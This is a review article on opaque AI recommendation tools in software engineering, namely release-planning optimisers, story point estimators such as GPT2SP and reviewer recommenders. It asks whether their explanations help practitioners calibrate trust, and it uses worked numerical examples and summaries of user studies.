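# Opaque AI Recommendation Tools in Software Engineering and Whether Explanations Calibrate Users' Trust

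## Why recommendation tools are hard to audit, and what calibrated trust means

Recommendation tools in software engineering propose, rank or score options for a person to decide on, or act on their own proposals unless someone intervenes. Teams use them to plan releases, estimate effort, assign work and judge whether a change is safe. Some use search algorithms or statistical models fitted to a project's records. Many newer ones use a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. These tools often give practitioners an answer without a reason they can check, so researchers have added explanations. Those explanations may help people follow correct recommendations and doubt wrong ones, or they may just make people more willing to follow any recommendation.

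### The decisions and the tools

Product managers choose what to build from long lists of features. *An Empirical Study on Decision making for Quality Requirements* (2018) counted 4,446 features that went through scope decisions over 36 software releases between 2010 and 2015. Optimisation tools search a list like that for the most valuable set of features that fits the budget.

Effort estimators predict the size of a work item from its title and description, usually in story points, a relative unit agile teams use to estimate effort. Assignment tools send a bug report to a team or a developer, and reviewer recommenders rank the colleagues who might check a code change. Before release, defect predictors score how likely a file or a single change is to contain a bug, and AI code reviewers comment on the change.

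The purpose of a recommender system, according to *Recommender Systems for Software Project Managers* (2021), is to narrow down the alternatives and give simple, actionable advice. The same paper warns that many software organisations have few people who understand how such a system works or can evaluate its output. In *Explainable AI for SE*, Tantithamthavorn, Cito and colleagues (2023) list some typical questions from users: why this person suits the task best, why the model flags this file as defective, and why this task needs the most effort.

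### Where the opacity comes from

Opacity here means that a user cannot find out, with reasonable effort, why a tool gave a particular output. Several quite different things can make a recommendation impossible to check, sometimes including the neural network, which people tend to blame. An explanation method that addresses one cause may not address the others.

The first obstacle to auditing is the model itself. A project manager can read and challenge a formula with five coefficients, but a large neural network has millions or billions of learned numbers, none of which stands for anything the manager would recognise. In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs the text of backlog items from 16 software projects. They capped the length of the reply and asked for a single number, so the estimates came with no reasons.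 Even without examples from the project, the estimates were good by the usual measure, tracking the teams' own story points better than a supervised deep learning model trained on 80% of the data.

A score can also be opaque when the arithmetic behind it is simple, as in a spreadsheet with fixed weights. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers et al., 2023) describes how Meta weighted a ranking of reviewers by how busy each candidate was. An engineer submitting a change sees a row of names with the top candidate on the left. That person may know the code best, or may know it passably and be less busy. Engineers noticed when the top candidate had little to recommend them besides a light workload, and looked further down the list. Release plans have a worse form of the same problem, because a product manager can't tell from a single total for customer value, cost and risk how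 much of one the plan gave up for another.

A recommendation tool learns from labels, which are recorded answers. Developers normally take these from what people did in the past, and use the same records as the ground truth for judging whether a recommendation is right. Shetty and colleagues did this with story points, as does most work on the subject. *On the Relationship Between Story Points and Development Effort* (Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro, 2022) compared teams' story points with development time for 37,440 user stories from 37 open-source projects. The correlation was strong in only 7% of the projects, medium in 58% and low in 35%. Story points are supposed to reflect complexity and uncertainty as well as hours, so a weak correlation with time does not by itself make them bad. But the estimates were often inconsistent within a single project too, and Tawosi and colleagues count 78% of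 cases as misestimates. A tool that matched these labels perfectly would reproduce the teams' estimation errors.

Rigby and colleagues point out that much of the literature on reviewer recommendation assumes that whoever reviewed a past change was the best choice, so a tool that proposes somebody better is marked wrong. A tool can also score reasonably well on historical data without being useful. They describe a recommender at Ericsson that placed the actual reviewer at an average rank of 2.7, but after checking 47 changes by hand, the researchers concluded that it reduced neither time nor workload and dropped it. Recommenders based on past reviews can also reproduce unfairness in those reviews. *A First Look at Fairness of Machine Learning Based Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) found discriminatory behaviour in two published recommenders on data from four open-source projects, although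 both rely on similarity matching and other designs might behave differently.

Secrecy also makes these tools hard to audit. Two of the four models in the story point experiment, from Google and OpenAI, are closed products that the researchers accessed through the vendors' interfaces. Outsiders cannot inspect the models' weights or training data, so they cannot rule out that the models were trained on some of the backlog items, which come from a published benchmark. Companies that build their own tools keep the data in-house. Meta's recommender, for instance, uses logs of how long each engineer has spent looking at a colleague's changes, and nobody outside Meta can check them.

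### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The last source of opacity probably matters most for planning, and it has little to do with the model. People learn when to doubt a tool by watching it fail, so they can't learn this if its failures are hidden from them.

Defect prediction is a mild case of the auditing problem. When a tool scores a code change as risky or safe, nobody knows yet whether it is right. Researchers call this delay verification latency, and *IRJIT* (2022) describes three possible outcomes. Someone may find a bug quickly and trace it to the change. If a fixed waiting period passes without a bug, the change is labelled clean. If a bug turns up after that, the label was wrong and somebody has to correct it. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes earlier work by Cabral, Minku and colleagues in which the delays ranged from one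 day to over 11 years, with medians typically near or below 90 days. That is slow, but a team finds out about a typical defect within a few months.

In other settings the outcome never arrives, because the decision itself prevents anyone from seeing it. The name for this is selective labels, and the standard example is bail. Judges learn whether a defendant reoffends only if they release that defendant. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) states the general case. Let X be what the decision-maker knows about a case, f(X) the model's score and τ the cut-off for acceptance. The decision-maker then sees the outcome Y only when

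f(X) ≥ τ.

For cases below the model's cutoff, auditors have a score but no outcome. They could measure accuracy on the accepted cases alone, which the paper treats as the naive solution, but that wouldn't show how accurate the model was for the people it rejected. More data of the same kind doesn't help. When a court detains a particular person, what would have happened had it released them is unidentifiable without further assumptions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

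For a tool that ranks feature requests, X is the request rather than the defendant, f(X) is its predicted value, and Y is the value customers would actually have got from it. If the tool ranks a poor feature too highly and the team builds it, the team can discover the mistake, but if the tool ranks an excellent feature too low, the team never builds it and sees no evidence of the mistake. Release plans are even harder to audit because each plan is a bundle of features, and a team ships only one version of a release and never sees how the rejected version would have sold.

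Even the data on accepted recommendations tends to be thin. Fabijan, Holmström Olsson and Bosch, in *Data-driven decision-making in product R&D*, report that companies often know too little about how customers use their products, which features they appreciate and which will bring in revenue. Holmström Olsson and Bosch, in *From opinions to data-driven software R&D*, call this the "open loop" problem, in which product management chooses features without timely, accurate feedback on whether the choice met a need. They propose running small experiments on features, and in three companies they saw more opportunity for data-driven development as a result. That seems right for a feature that a team can build in rough form and show to some customers, but it is hard to see how it would work for a whole release.

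Effort estimates fall in between. The team eventually learns how long the item took. But if it planned the fortnight around an estimate of eight points, the work may have grown or shrunk to fit the estimate, which would then have partly determined the outcome.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on a tool when a wrong answer would have bad consequences. It is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person follows, changes or rejects the tool's advice. Trustworthiness is how far the tool deserves that trust.

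Whether developers trust a tool often doesn't match whether they follow its recommendations. A developer with a deadline in an hour may accept an estimate without believing it. Another may trust the tool but override its estimate because a manager has already promised a date.

Software engineering researchers have been careless about the distinction. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) searched 2,670 papers published in five leading conferences and journals between 2022 and 2024, and found 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined trust, and one used an established model of it from another field. The search would have missed papers that discuss trust only in the body text, but those are unlikely to define it carefully.

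Several of the articles that prompted the review, some with authors from companies that sell the tools, measure trust by the acceptance rate, which is the share of suggestions that developers accept. Baltes and colleagues object that this treats an attitude as a behaviour and ignores other influences on behaviour, such as time pressure. Their other objection, which seems more serious, is that even if acceptance did measure trust, it wouldn't show whether the trust was appropriate. They don't reject the measure, and cite work suggesting that it can serve as a proxy for trust when researchers compare two ways of presenting the same suggestion. Questionnaires have their own weakness, because a person can tick "I would rely on this tool" without risking anything.

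Baltes and colleagues observe that when an AI tool introduces a bug, the consequences often come later and fall on somebody else, such as a reviewer or a security team, and the developer who accepted the output may have left the company by then. An individual can therefore rationally feel little risk while the organisation faces a lot. Teams may also transfer their trust from the assistant to the tests and reviews that are supposed to catch its errors. These checks offer real protection for code, but there is no test suite for a release plan.

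How much trust is appropriate also depends on how the tool is used. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, argue against treating trust as one measurable property of a system. If a developer reads a generated patch before accepting it, for example, the main concern is whether the patch is correct and fits the surrounding code. If an agent commits the same patch without review, the main concerns are how bad a failure would be and how soon anyone would notice. This framework is conceptual and has no data behind it yet, but the point also applies to tools that assign bug reports by default.

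### Calibrated trust, with numbers

Trust is calibrated when it matches the tool's reliability, both overall and, more importantly, on each recommendation.

Suppose a tool is right 80 times in 100. Ana trusts all 100 of its recommendations. Omar trusts 75 of the 80 right ones and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. Lena has heard that the tool is right 80% of the time, so she trusts 80 recommendations picked at random. On average, 64 of those are right and 16 are wrong. For simplicity, assume all three act on what they trust. A good call in the table means following a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one.

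| | Right ones trusted (of 80) | Wrong ones trusted (of 20) | Total trusted | Discrimination | Good calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 100 | 0 points | 80 |
| Omar | 75 (94%) | 5 (25%) | 80 | 69 points | 90 |
| Lena | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 80 | 0 points | 68 |

Discrimination is how much more often a person trusts or follows correct advice than incorrect advice. For Omar, it is 94% minus 25%, or about 69 percentage points. For Ana and Lena, it is zero. Overreliance is following incorrect advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Ana overrelies 20 times and never underrelies, while Omar does each 5 times.

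Ana would score highest on a questionnaire that measured only trust in the tool, although she catches none of its errors. Omar and Lena would score the same, although Omar catches 15 errors and Lena about 4. Lena's overall trust matches the tool's reliability exactly, but she still makes fewer good decisions than Ana, so matching trust to the tool's average reliability is not enough to ensure good decisions.

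The same arithmetic applies to explanations. Say the vendor adds an explanation panel and Omar goes from trusting 80 recommendations to trusting 90. This would look like a success in a study that measured average trust. But only 5 of the recommendations he hadn't trusted before were right, so at least 5 of the 10 he newly trusts must be wrong, and at best he makes as many correct decisions as before.

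Omar's way is not always better, because working out which estimates to doubt takes effort. If checking an estimate takes an hour and a wrong one wastes ten minutes, Ana's policy is more sensible. Blanket trust may be fine with a tool that is right 99 times in 100.

The idea of calibration comes from research on automation, and Baltes and colleagues trace it to a 2004 model by Lee and See. That model also separates resolution (how far trust moves when the tool's capability changes) from specificity (how finely trust depends on the particular system or situation). Discrimination as defined here is close to specificity at the level of a single recommendation. Philosophers also require that trust rest on good evidence. Someone who reads forged performance reports may have good reason to trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and someone else may reach the right level of trust by luck.

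Discrimination is hard to compute for planning tools because it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Researchers can usually find this out for bug routing or defect prediction, or can at least plant errors on purpose. But with a release plan, they mostly can't identify the 20 wrong answers, for the reasons above.

### How far developers say they trust AI

Developer surveys measure average trust, so they can't show whether anyone's trust is well placed, but they do show that developers' trust is conditional. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48.0% of 14,304 respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Only 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions, and 12.3% said they do not trust it for most work tasks.

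Stack Overflow adds up the positive answers to get 87% with some level of trust, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is weak because the 2025 survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI output, whereas the 87% includes people who trust AI "for low-risk work tasks only". The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reported a ten-point fall on the 2025 question. Our World in Data also notes that the respondents are not a random sample of developers. The questions concern AI tools in general, but if nearly half of developers make their trust conditional on easy verification, a tool that ranks requirements or proposes a release plan is among the least likely to meet that condition.

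### The kinds of explanation on offer

Most explanations that researchers have tried on these tools are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method or another call to the model generates them after the tool has produced its output. They fall into a few types.

- Word or feature weights mark which parts of the input pushed the output up or down, and methods such as LIME and SHAP get them by altering the input and watching what changes.
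- Similar past cases set the new item beside old ones, for example three earlier tickets that the team put at 5, 5 and 8 points.
- What-if statements name a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "without the payment interface, this would be a 5".
- Written reasons are sentences in ordinary language, nowadays usually from an LLM.
- Confidence scores are the tool's own number for how likely its output is to be right, with no account of why.
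- Links to sources point to the requirement, document or code on which the answer supposedly rests, something that 93% of respondents to the 2026 Stack Overflow survey called at least somewhat important.

These explanations address some sources of opacity better than others, and none can supply an outcome that nobody observed. Feature weights address unreadable parameters and may help with a score that merges several aims, but they do nothing about bad labels. For example, an accurate explanation of a story point estimate could show only that the model has learned the team's habit of giving an 8 to anything that mentions the database. Similar past cases help a little more with bad labels, because the user can look at the old labels and disagree with them. A confidence score is the most direct guide to when to doubt a recommendation, provided the score is reliable.

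Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, reviewed 217 studies of advice-giving systems and found that researchers have looked to explanations as a way to increase trust since the expert systems of earlier decades. It is therefore not obvious that designers have wanted explanations to produce doubt. Nunes and Jannach note that an explanation can help a user decide better or persuade the user towards a particular choice. But explanations do not persuade reliably. In the studies that Baltes and colleagues cite, they did not consistently raise trust and in many cases lowered it, as they should when they expose a mistake.

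Whether an explanation can expose a mistake depends partly on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what determined the output. A fluent explanation unrelated to how the tool reached its answer may be as persuasive as a faithful one. Evidence on faithfulness is thin, especially for planning. Le and Le's *From Black-Box to Glass-Box*, which searched the literature in January 2026, found 59 studies of explainable AI in software engineering, only 8 of which dealt with requirements and design. None of the 59 fully validated the faithfulness of its explanations, and 16 did so partially. Partial validation was less common in studies of LLM-based tools (4 of 37) than in the rest (12 of 22).

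## Choosing requirements for the next release with optimisation software

Software companies almost always have more feature requests than they can afford to build. To choose what to build over the coming months, some product managers estimate each requirement's value and cost, then use a program to search for the most valuable set that fits the budget. Researchers call this choice the next release problem.

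### The problem and a small example

Suppose there are n requirements, and requirement i has value vᵢ and cost cᵢ. Let xᵢ be 1 if the requirement goes into the release and 0 if it waits, and let B be the budget. The task is to

maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B.

Most versions add dependencies, for example that a team can't build online refunds before online payment.

Take a budget of 10 and four requirements. A costs 6 and is worth 9. B and C each cost 5 and are worth 7. D costs 4 and is worth 5. A won't fit alongside B or C, because either pair would cost 11, which leaves these plans as the serious candidates:

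| Plan | Cost | Value if A is worth 9 | Value if A is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+D | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| B+C | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| B+D or C+D | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| A alone | 6 | 9 | 8 |

When A's value is 9, two plans tie. If somebody lowers it to 8, B+C becomes the best plan, and A drops out of the release although it is still the most valuable requirement. D also drops out, even though its numbers haven't changed.

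A lost because it leaves 4 units of budget that only D can use. At a value of 8, A does return less per unit of cost (1.33) than B or C (1.40). But raising its value to 8.9 would give it the best ratio of the four, 1.48, and A+D would still lose by 13.9 to 14.

A fixed budget also hides the question of whether a little more money would buy a much better release. Domínguez-Ríos, Chicano and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient anytime algorithms to solve the bi-objective Next Release Problem*, credit Bagnall and colleagues with the original problem and Zhang and colleagues with a version that turns the budget into a second objective. In the form they use, each stakeholder k has a weight wₖ, and sₖ is 1 only if the release contains everything that stakeholder asked for. The program then has to

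maximise Σ wₖsₖ and minimise Σ cᵢxᵢ

at the same time. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. The plans that nothing dominates form the Pareto front, and the manager chooses among them.

That choice can involve many plans. If A is worth 8 and there is no budget limit, the four requirements allow 16 plans, from building nothing to building everything, and only A+D is dominated by another plan. A common shortcut is to merge value and cost into one weighted score, but some plans on the front, such as A+B (cost 11, value 15), don't have the best score under any weights. In the larger test problems that Domínguez-Ríos and colleagues cite, weighted scores could find fewer than 6% of the best trade-offs.

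### Why a plan can be opaque when every input is visible

In the example, a manager can list all the plans and see why A wasn't chosen. With 30 requirements there are over a billion plans, too many to list. Whether a requirement is included still depends on how it combines with all the others, so the manager can't explain the choice from its value and cost alone.

ReleasePlanner is a web-based tool that researchers at the University of Calgary have studied for years. *Explaining Product Release Planning Results Using Concept Analysis*, by Du, Zimmermann and Ruhe, describes a project based on real data with 31 features and 18 stakeholders. Stakeholders could score each feature on value, urgency and competitiveness, for up to 1,674 scores, which the tool combines using separate weights for stakeholders, criteria and releases. A manager could inspect every score and still not know why a feature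 was postponed. According to Du and colleagues, earlier experiments found that users had more confidence in the plans they made by hand, mainly because they couldn't follow how the tool reached its own.

The search procedure doesn't provide a usable reason for its choice either. *Data-Driven Search-based Software Engineering* (Nair, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual evolutionary method, in which the program generates random solutions, scores them, recombines them, keeps the best and repeats for many generations. A record of that process would be a long list of random changes that scored well enough to be kept. Exact solvers can at least prove that no plan scores higher, but that proof wouldn't help a product manager explain the decision to a disappointed customer.

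Settings that users may not think of as inputs can also change the plan. *The Weights can be Harmful* (Chen and Li, 2022) compared two ways of using a stakeholder's stated weights on software optimisation problems in general. A program can search directly for the best weighted score, or search for the whole Pareto front and apply the weights at the end. Given enough computing time, the second way found significantly better solutions in up to 77% of cases. The method for putting objectives on a common scale also significantly affected the weighted search, and no method was best everywhere. So two managers with the same requirements and priorities could get different plans because their tools rescale cost differently.

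### Four explanations of the same plan

Suppose the tool has recommended B+C, with A at 8, and a manager wants to know why A is missing.

A sensitivity analysis shows how much an input must change to alter the plan. Here A returns to the plan if its value rises above 9, its cost falls to 5 or the budget grows to 11. This is probably the most useful answer for deciding how much to trust the plan. If the manager knows that A's value was a guess between 7 and 10, the choice between the two plans is little better than a guess too. Van den Akker, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2006), in *Software product release planning through optimization and what-if analysis*, built a planning tool around changing an assumption and solving again.

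With hundreds of inputs, somebody has to decide which ones to vary. Du, Zimmermann and Ruhe ran 10 scenarios through ReleasePlanner, collected 35 plans and looked for patterns in the resulting 1,085 placements of features. In one pattern, about 51% of features with a certain resource profile went into the first release, but among those that also had a high competitiveness score, 99% did. The second group had only 119 placements, and because each feature appears once in each plan, as few as four features could account for all of them. The pattern is also a correlation across the tool's outputs, so it may not match the calculation that placed any particular feature.

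A contrastive answer compares the plan with the one the user expected. For "why not A?", the tool forces A in, solves again and reports that the best plan that includes A is A+D, which is worth 13 instead of 14 and drops B and C. In *An Explanation Oriented Dialogue Approach and Its Application to Wicked Planning Problems*, Du, Richter and Ruhe (2006) designed a similar dialogue for ReleasePlanner. When a stakeholder asks to move a requirement to release 1, the tool lists the requirements that must move with it because of dependencies, others that the optimiser has shifted, and those that have lost their place despite high votes. The user can then accept the new plan, keep the old one or raise another concern.

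They call this a forward explanation because it describes what would follow from a different choice. A backward explanation points to the rule or constraint that forced the original choice. Their stated aims were to get more people to accept plans and to improve the plans themselves, and they were willing to give up some correctness to keep explanations simple. This is risky if users are supposed to catch errors. In the example, A's only disadvantage is one point of value, and a simplified explanation that left out the size of the gap would make a near-tie look like a clear result.

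Short decision rules summarise many plans. A rule for this example might be "with a budget of 10, leave A out if its value is below 9". It is easy to remember and challenge, but it holds only while the other requirements keep their current values and costs. If D became worth 7, A+D would again be the best plan and the rule would be wrong.

The last approach is to let the user steer the search. The manager fixes A in the plan, or says which of two candidates looks better, and the program continues. Lustosa, Patel and colleagues (2021) describe in *SNEAK* one such system by Araújo and colleagues, in which people rate whole candidate solutions until a learning model has seen enough ratings to take over. Fatigue limits this approach. Lustosa and colleagues cite a case from cost estimation in which expert panels needed three three-hour meetings to agree on how 10 variables affected 10 examples.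 Their own tool, SNEAK, groups similar solutions, asks only about the features that best separate the groups, and discards half the candidates after each answer. It handled models with 1,000 variables in about six rounds of four questions, and its solutions were within 3% of the best in the sample.

Steering gives the manager control over the plan but doesn't explain it. A manager who insists on A gets a plan that includes it, but learns nothing about whether insisting was wise unless the tool also reports the lost point of value. People may well trust a plan more when they have helped to make it, even if the plan is bad.

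### Explaining optimisation with a few dozen examples

More recently, Rayegan and Menzies (2025), in *Minimal Data, Maximum Clarity*, propose using less data as a heuristic for getting short rules out of an optimiser. A decision tree learned from tens of thousands of examples can run to many pages, but they argue that one learned from 32 well-chosen examples takes up no more than 16 lines.

Their program, EZR, starts with a table of options whose inputs are known but whose results are expensive to obtain. Finding out the results for one option is called labelling it. EZR scores a labelled option x by its distance from an imaginary option that is perfect on every goal:

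d(x) = √ Σ (oᵢ(x) − hᵢ)²

where oᵢ(x) is the option's result on goal i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and hᵢ is 1 for a goal to maximise and 0 for a goal to minimise. It then works as follows.

1. Label four options at random.
2. Rank the N labelled options by distance, and put the top √N in a group called "best" and the others in a group called "rest".
3. Use a simple statistical classifier (naive Bayes) to find the unlabelled option that looks most like "best" and least like "rest", and label that one. Go back to step 2 until the budget, normally 50 labels, runs out.
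4. Fit a small decision tree to the labelled options, splitting them so that options with similar distances end up together.
5. Run new options through the tree, label the ten most promising and recommend the best of them.

Rayegan and Menzies tested EZR on 60 datasets, 25 of them about configuring software systems. They compared it with five regression methods that had every label in the training data. On 46 datasets, EZR's choice scored at least 90% as well as the best competitor's. EZR's "minimal" label budget could still be large. For datasets with 20 or more inputs, it was generally 10% of the training data plus ten, which came to 8,010 labels in one case.

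None of the 60 datasets is a next release problem. The closest are models of software projects, and the results on those are mixed. EZR passed 90% on all four datasets from XOMO, which covers risk, effort, defects and schedule. On the four from POM3, a model of agile projects, it reached between 67% and 85%. The short tree might carry over to release planning, but the method's main benefit, scoring fewer candidates, would matter little there because once the estimates exist, scoring another plan is just addition.

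The demonstration of that tree uses 1,001 hypothetical projects with 20 inputs and five goals. One project falls in a group that scores 55, on a scale where 0 is the median project and 100 the best. A manager who is asked why it isn't among the top options can trace its path through the tree and answer that its analysts aren't capable enough, because a neighbouring group with better analysts scores 76. This is much easier to follow than a chart of 20 weights. But each of those groups contains two projects, which is too few to support Rayegan and Menzies' suggestion that hiring or training better analysts could significantly improve the outcome.

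People can misread even a readable rule. One split in the tree sends projects with a team score of 4 or less towards the better groups. The input table defines that score as how well the team works together, but the walkthrough describes a low value as indicating a smaller and probably more cohesive team. The rule doesn't mention size, and a low score would ordinarily mean a less cohesive team. A manager given the same rule could invent an equally plausible explanation. The tree also predicts a single distance that merges all five goals, so it can't show whether a project scored badly on risk or on effort.

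Rayegan and Menzies compared EZR's explanations with those of LIME, SHAP and a similar method by working through a list of typical user questions themselves. They also trained another predictor on only the inputs that EZR ranked highest, and compared its results with those from inputs chosen by SHAP and by two statistical ranking methods, ReliefF and ANOVA. This tests whether the inputs carry useful information. They did not run a study with practitioners, so there is no evidence yet on whether EZR's trees help anyone reject a poor recommendation.

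### User studies of planning and prioritisation tools

The most direct evidence comes from the group behind the ReleasePlanner dialogue. Du and Ruhe (2009), in *Does explanation improve the acceptance of decision support for product release planning?*, ran a three-stage experiment with ten graduate students and five project managers. They used three machine-learning techniques to extract patterns from the tool's plans and showed participants these patterns as explanations. Participants' confidence in the plans and trust in the tool went up. The three techniques did not differ significantly, but with 15 people the experiment could have missed quite a large difference. *Two machine-learning techniques for mining solutions of the ReleasePlanner™ decision support system* (2014) also reports better acceptance, but it concerns the same tool and line of work, so it may not be independent evidence.

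In the 2009 paper, explanation seems to have improved users' acceptance, but that doesn't show that they should have been more accepting. Benestad and Hannay (2011), in *A Comparison of Model-based and Judgment-based Release Planning in Incremental Software Projects*, interviewed expert planners in three organisations and compared the factors the planners considered with those in published planning models. The factors overlapped a lot, but the models coped badly with requirements and priorities that keep changing, and with decisions that somebody simply has the authority to make. A manager who prefers a handmade plan may have one of these problems in mind, in which case an explanation that persuades the manager to accept the software's plan makes things worse.

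OpenReq, a European research project, developed recommenders for requirements work. *Needs and Challenges for a Platform to Support Large-scale Requirements Engineering* (Fucci, Palomares and colleagues, 2018) reports the project's multiple case study of what companies needed, and its co-authors included staff from Qt, Siemens and the telecoms company WindTre. Alexander Felfernig, who also co-wrote that paper, described methods for prioritising requirements in *AI Techniques for Software Requirements Prioritization* (2021). One method is for stakeholders who want the same requirement in different releases. The tool looks for changes that would make their preferences consistent and counts how many each person would have to accept. The count is a good explanation in one respect, because a stakeholder can check it and object to giving up more than the others, but it doesn't show whether the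 agreed plan is good.

Other studies are smaller or ask different questions. *Req-Rec* (2025) describes a recommender that suggests requirements based on what people with similar ratings wanted. Ten master's students filled in a printed rating grid for a university enrolment system, and a later online version collected feedback on the recommendations. *Recommending and Release Planning of User-Driven Functionality Deletion for Mobile Apps* (2024) describes a tool that recommends features to remove. In a survey, users consistently disliked the features that the tool had correctly picked for deletion, which supports the recommendations but doesn't test whether people rely on them. In *Towards Human-AI Synergy in Requirements Engineering*, Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2025) plan to record trust calibration in a trial with an engineering team. Their tool drafts acceptance criteria, the conditions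 a finished feature has to meet, and they have a prototype but no results yet.

None of these studies measured discrimination, the ability to tell good release plans from bad ones. There appears to be no published experiment in which people saw both kinds of plan, with and without explanations, and researchers counted how many of each they accepted.

### What would make a plan correct

Part of the reason is that bad plans are hard to identify. Du, Richter and Ruhe class release planning as a "wicked" problem, meaning that its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and that different stakeholders see them differently. In *Asymmetric Release Planning* (2019), six managers each chose features for a release. Between them they picked 29 different features, and only three appear in all six plans. The researchers scored each plan on how much satisfaction it would produce and how much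 dissatisfaction the omissions would cause. One manager's plan beat the other five on both measures, but this doesn't settle which plan is best, because the scores come from estimates of what stakeholders want.

Adding up values can also be wrong in principle. If B and C are two ways for customers to do the same thing, a release with both isn't worth 14. *Dependency-Aware Software Release Planning through Mining User Preferences* (2017) addresses this by having the optimiser account for users' preferences across features. For 27 features of an industrial product, the researchers gathered 176 records of users' preferences and generated a million more by resampling them. Resampling smooths the data but doesn't add the opinions of users who weren't asked.

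Even after a release ships, it is hard to tell whether the right requirements were chosen, because nobody observes the value of the features left out. Karlsson (2006), in a thesis on release planning, describes three case studies in which people looked back after a release and judged whether the right requirements had gone in. Hindsight probably improves the estimates for features that customers have used, but the value of the rejected features still has to be estimated.

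Researchers could now test a narrower kind of correctness, namely whether a plan is the best one under a fixed set of estimates. If A is worth 8, for example, simple arithmetic shows that B+C beats A+D. An experimenter could show some managers the better plan and others the worse one, or plant a mistyped cost or a broken dependency, and see which explanations help them notice. A contrastive answer should expose A+D quickly, because forcing B and C in would raise the total. It would not reveal that A's value was wrong from the start, but a sensitivity analysis would at least give the manager a reason to check it.

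## Story point estimation: the GPT2SP tool, its user survey and its replication

Effort estimates are easier to check than release plans, because researchers can at least compare a tool's estimates with the team's own story points. GPT2SP is a research tool that estimates story points from the text of an issue (a work item in a tracking system such as Jira). It explains each estimate in two ways. Its developers surveyed practitioners about the explanations, and another group later re-ran the accuracy tests. Few planning tools have evidence on both their reliability and users' trust in them.

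### How GPT2SP makes an estimate

GPT2SP builds on Deep-SE, a neural network from *A deep learning model for estimating story points* (Choetkiertikul, Dam et al., 2016). Deep-SE turns each word of an issue into a list of numbers, combines these lists in sequence into one list for the whole text, transforms that list several times and computes a story point value from the result. It gives no reason for the value. Its developers tested it on 23,313 issues from 16 open-source projects, and much later work uses the same data.

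Fu and Tantithamthavorn's *GPT2SP* kept the data but replaced the network with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI trained on 8 million web pages. An issue goes through four steps.

1. The program splits the text into pieces. Common words stay whole, but a rare one such as "ExpressionExecutionException" becomes "Exp", "ression", "Exec", "ution" and "Exception", so the model can handle words it has never seen.
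2. It represents each piece and its position as a list of 768 numbers.
3. Twelve layers of the network update these lists. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier pieces into later ones, with more weight on the pieces that seem most relevant.
4. A small network at the end turns the result into a single number, where GPT-2 would normally predict the next word.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn trained a separate GPT2SP model for each project on the oldest 60% of its issues, used the next 20% to choose the best version, and tested that version on the newest 20%. Splitting the issues by date mirrors the situation of a real team, which has only past issues to learn from.

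### Word weights by Integrated Gradients

The first explanation highlights the words that pushed the estimate up or down. It uses Integrated Gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. Let x be the numbers that represent the issue, x′ the numbers for a blank baseline text, and F the model. The weight of the i-th number is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

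The method starts from the blank text and fades in the real issue as α goes from 0 to 1. At each point, the derivative measures how much the estimate would move if only the i-th number changed slightly. The integral averages these sensitivities, and multiplying the average by the number's total change gives its share of the estimate. A word's weight is the sum of its numbers' shares, and all the weights add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the estimates for the issue and the blank text.

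An invented model scores issues using only two words. A blank issue gets 2 points, "Windows" adds 2, and "SDK" adds 1 more only if "Windows" is also present, so an issue with both words gets 5. If w and s run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), then F = 2 + 2w + ws. When both words fade in together (w = s = α, with α rising from 0 to 1), the sensitivity to "Windows" is 2 + α, which averages 2.5, and the sensitivity to "SDK" is α, which averages 0.5. These averages are the two words' weights. They add up to 3, the difference between 5 and the blank issue's 2, and the method splits the point that needed both words evenly between them.

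GPT2SP's web page shows the weights on a scale from −1 to 1, with green for words that raised the estimate and red for words that lowered it. Fu and Tantithamthavorn present the tool as interpretable by design because of its attention mechanism. That claim is overstated, because the weights come from Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method. Unlike LIME, it needs access to the model's gradients, but it would also work on Deep-SE's network.

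A large weight for "Windows" may reflect the team's past habits in scoring Windows issues and not how hard the work is.

### Past issues that can only agree

For the second explanation, the tool finds issues in the project's training data that contain the word with the most weight and have the same story points as the new estimate. It shows up to three of them as supporting examples.

The published demonstration uses the issue "Windows: Windows 10 SDK is not detected" from Titanium, a toolkit for building mobile apps. GPT2SP estimates 5 points, which matches the team's figure, and gives "Windows" the most weight. It then shows three past issues, TIMOB-17845, TIMOB-17846 and TIMOB-17847, which all contain "Windows" and have 5 points. Fu and Tantithamthavorn conclude that issues with similar story points often share keywords, and that the tool may help teams estimate consistently.

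The three examples can't support that conclusion, because the tool chose them for having the same word and the same estimate. Suppose that 30 past issues mention Windows, and that 12 were estimated at 3 points, 10 at 5 points and 8 at 8 points. Whichever of these estimates the model predicts, the search will find three examples that match it. If the model predicts 5, the user never sees the 20 issues with other estimates. The search can give users a reason to doubt a prediction only when it finds no examples. A count of all 30 issues by estimate would be less misleading, and would show that the word "Windows" is a weak predictor of story points.

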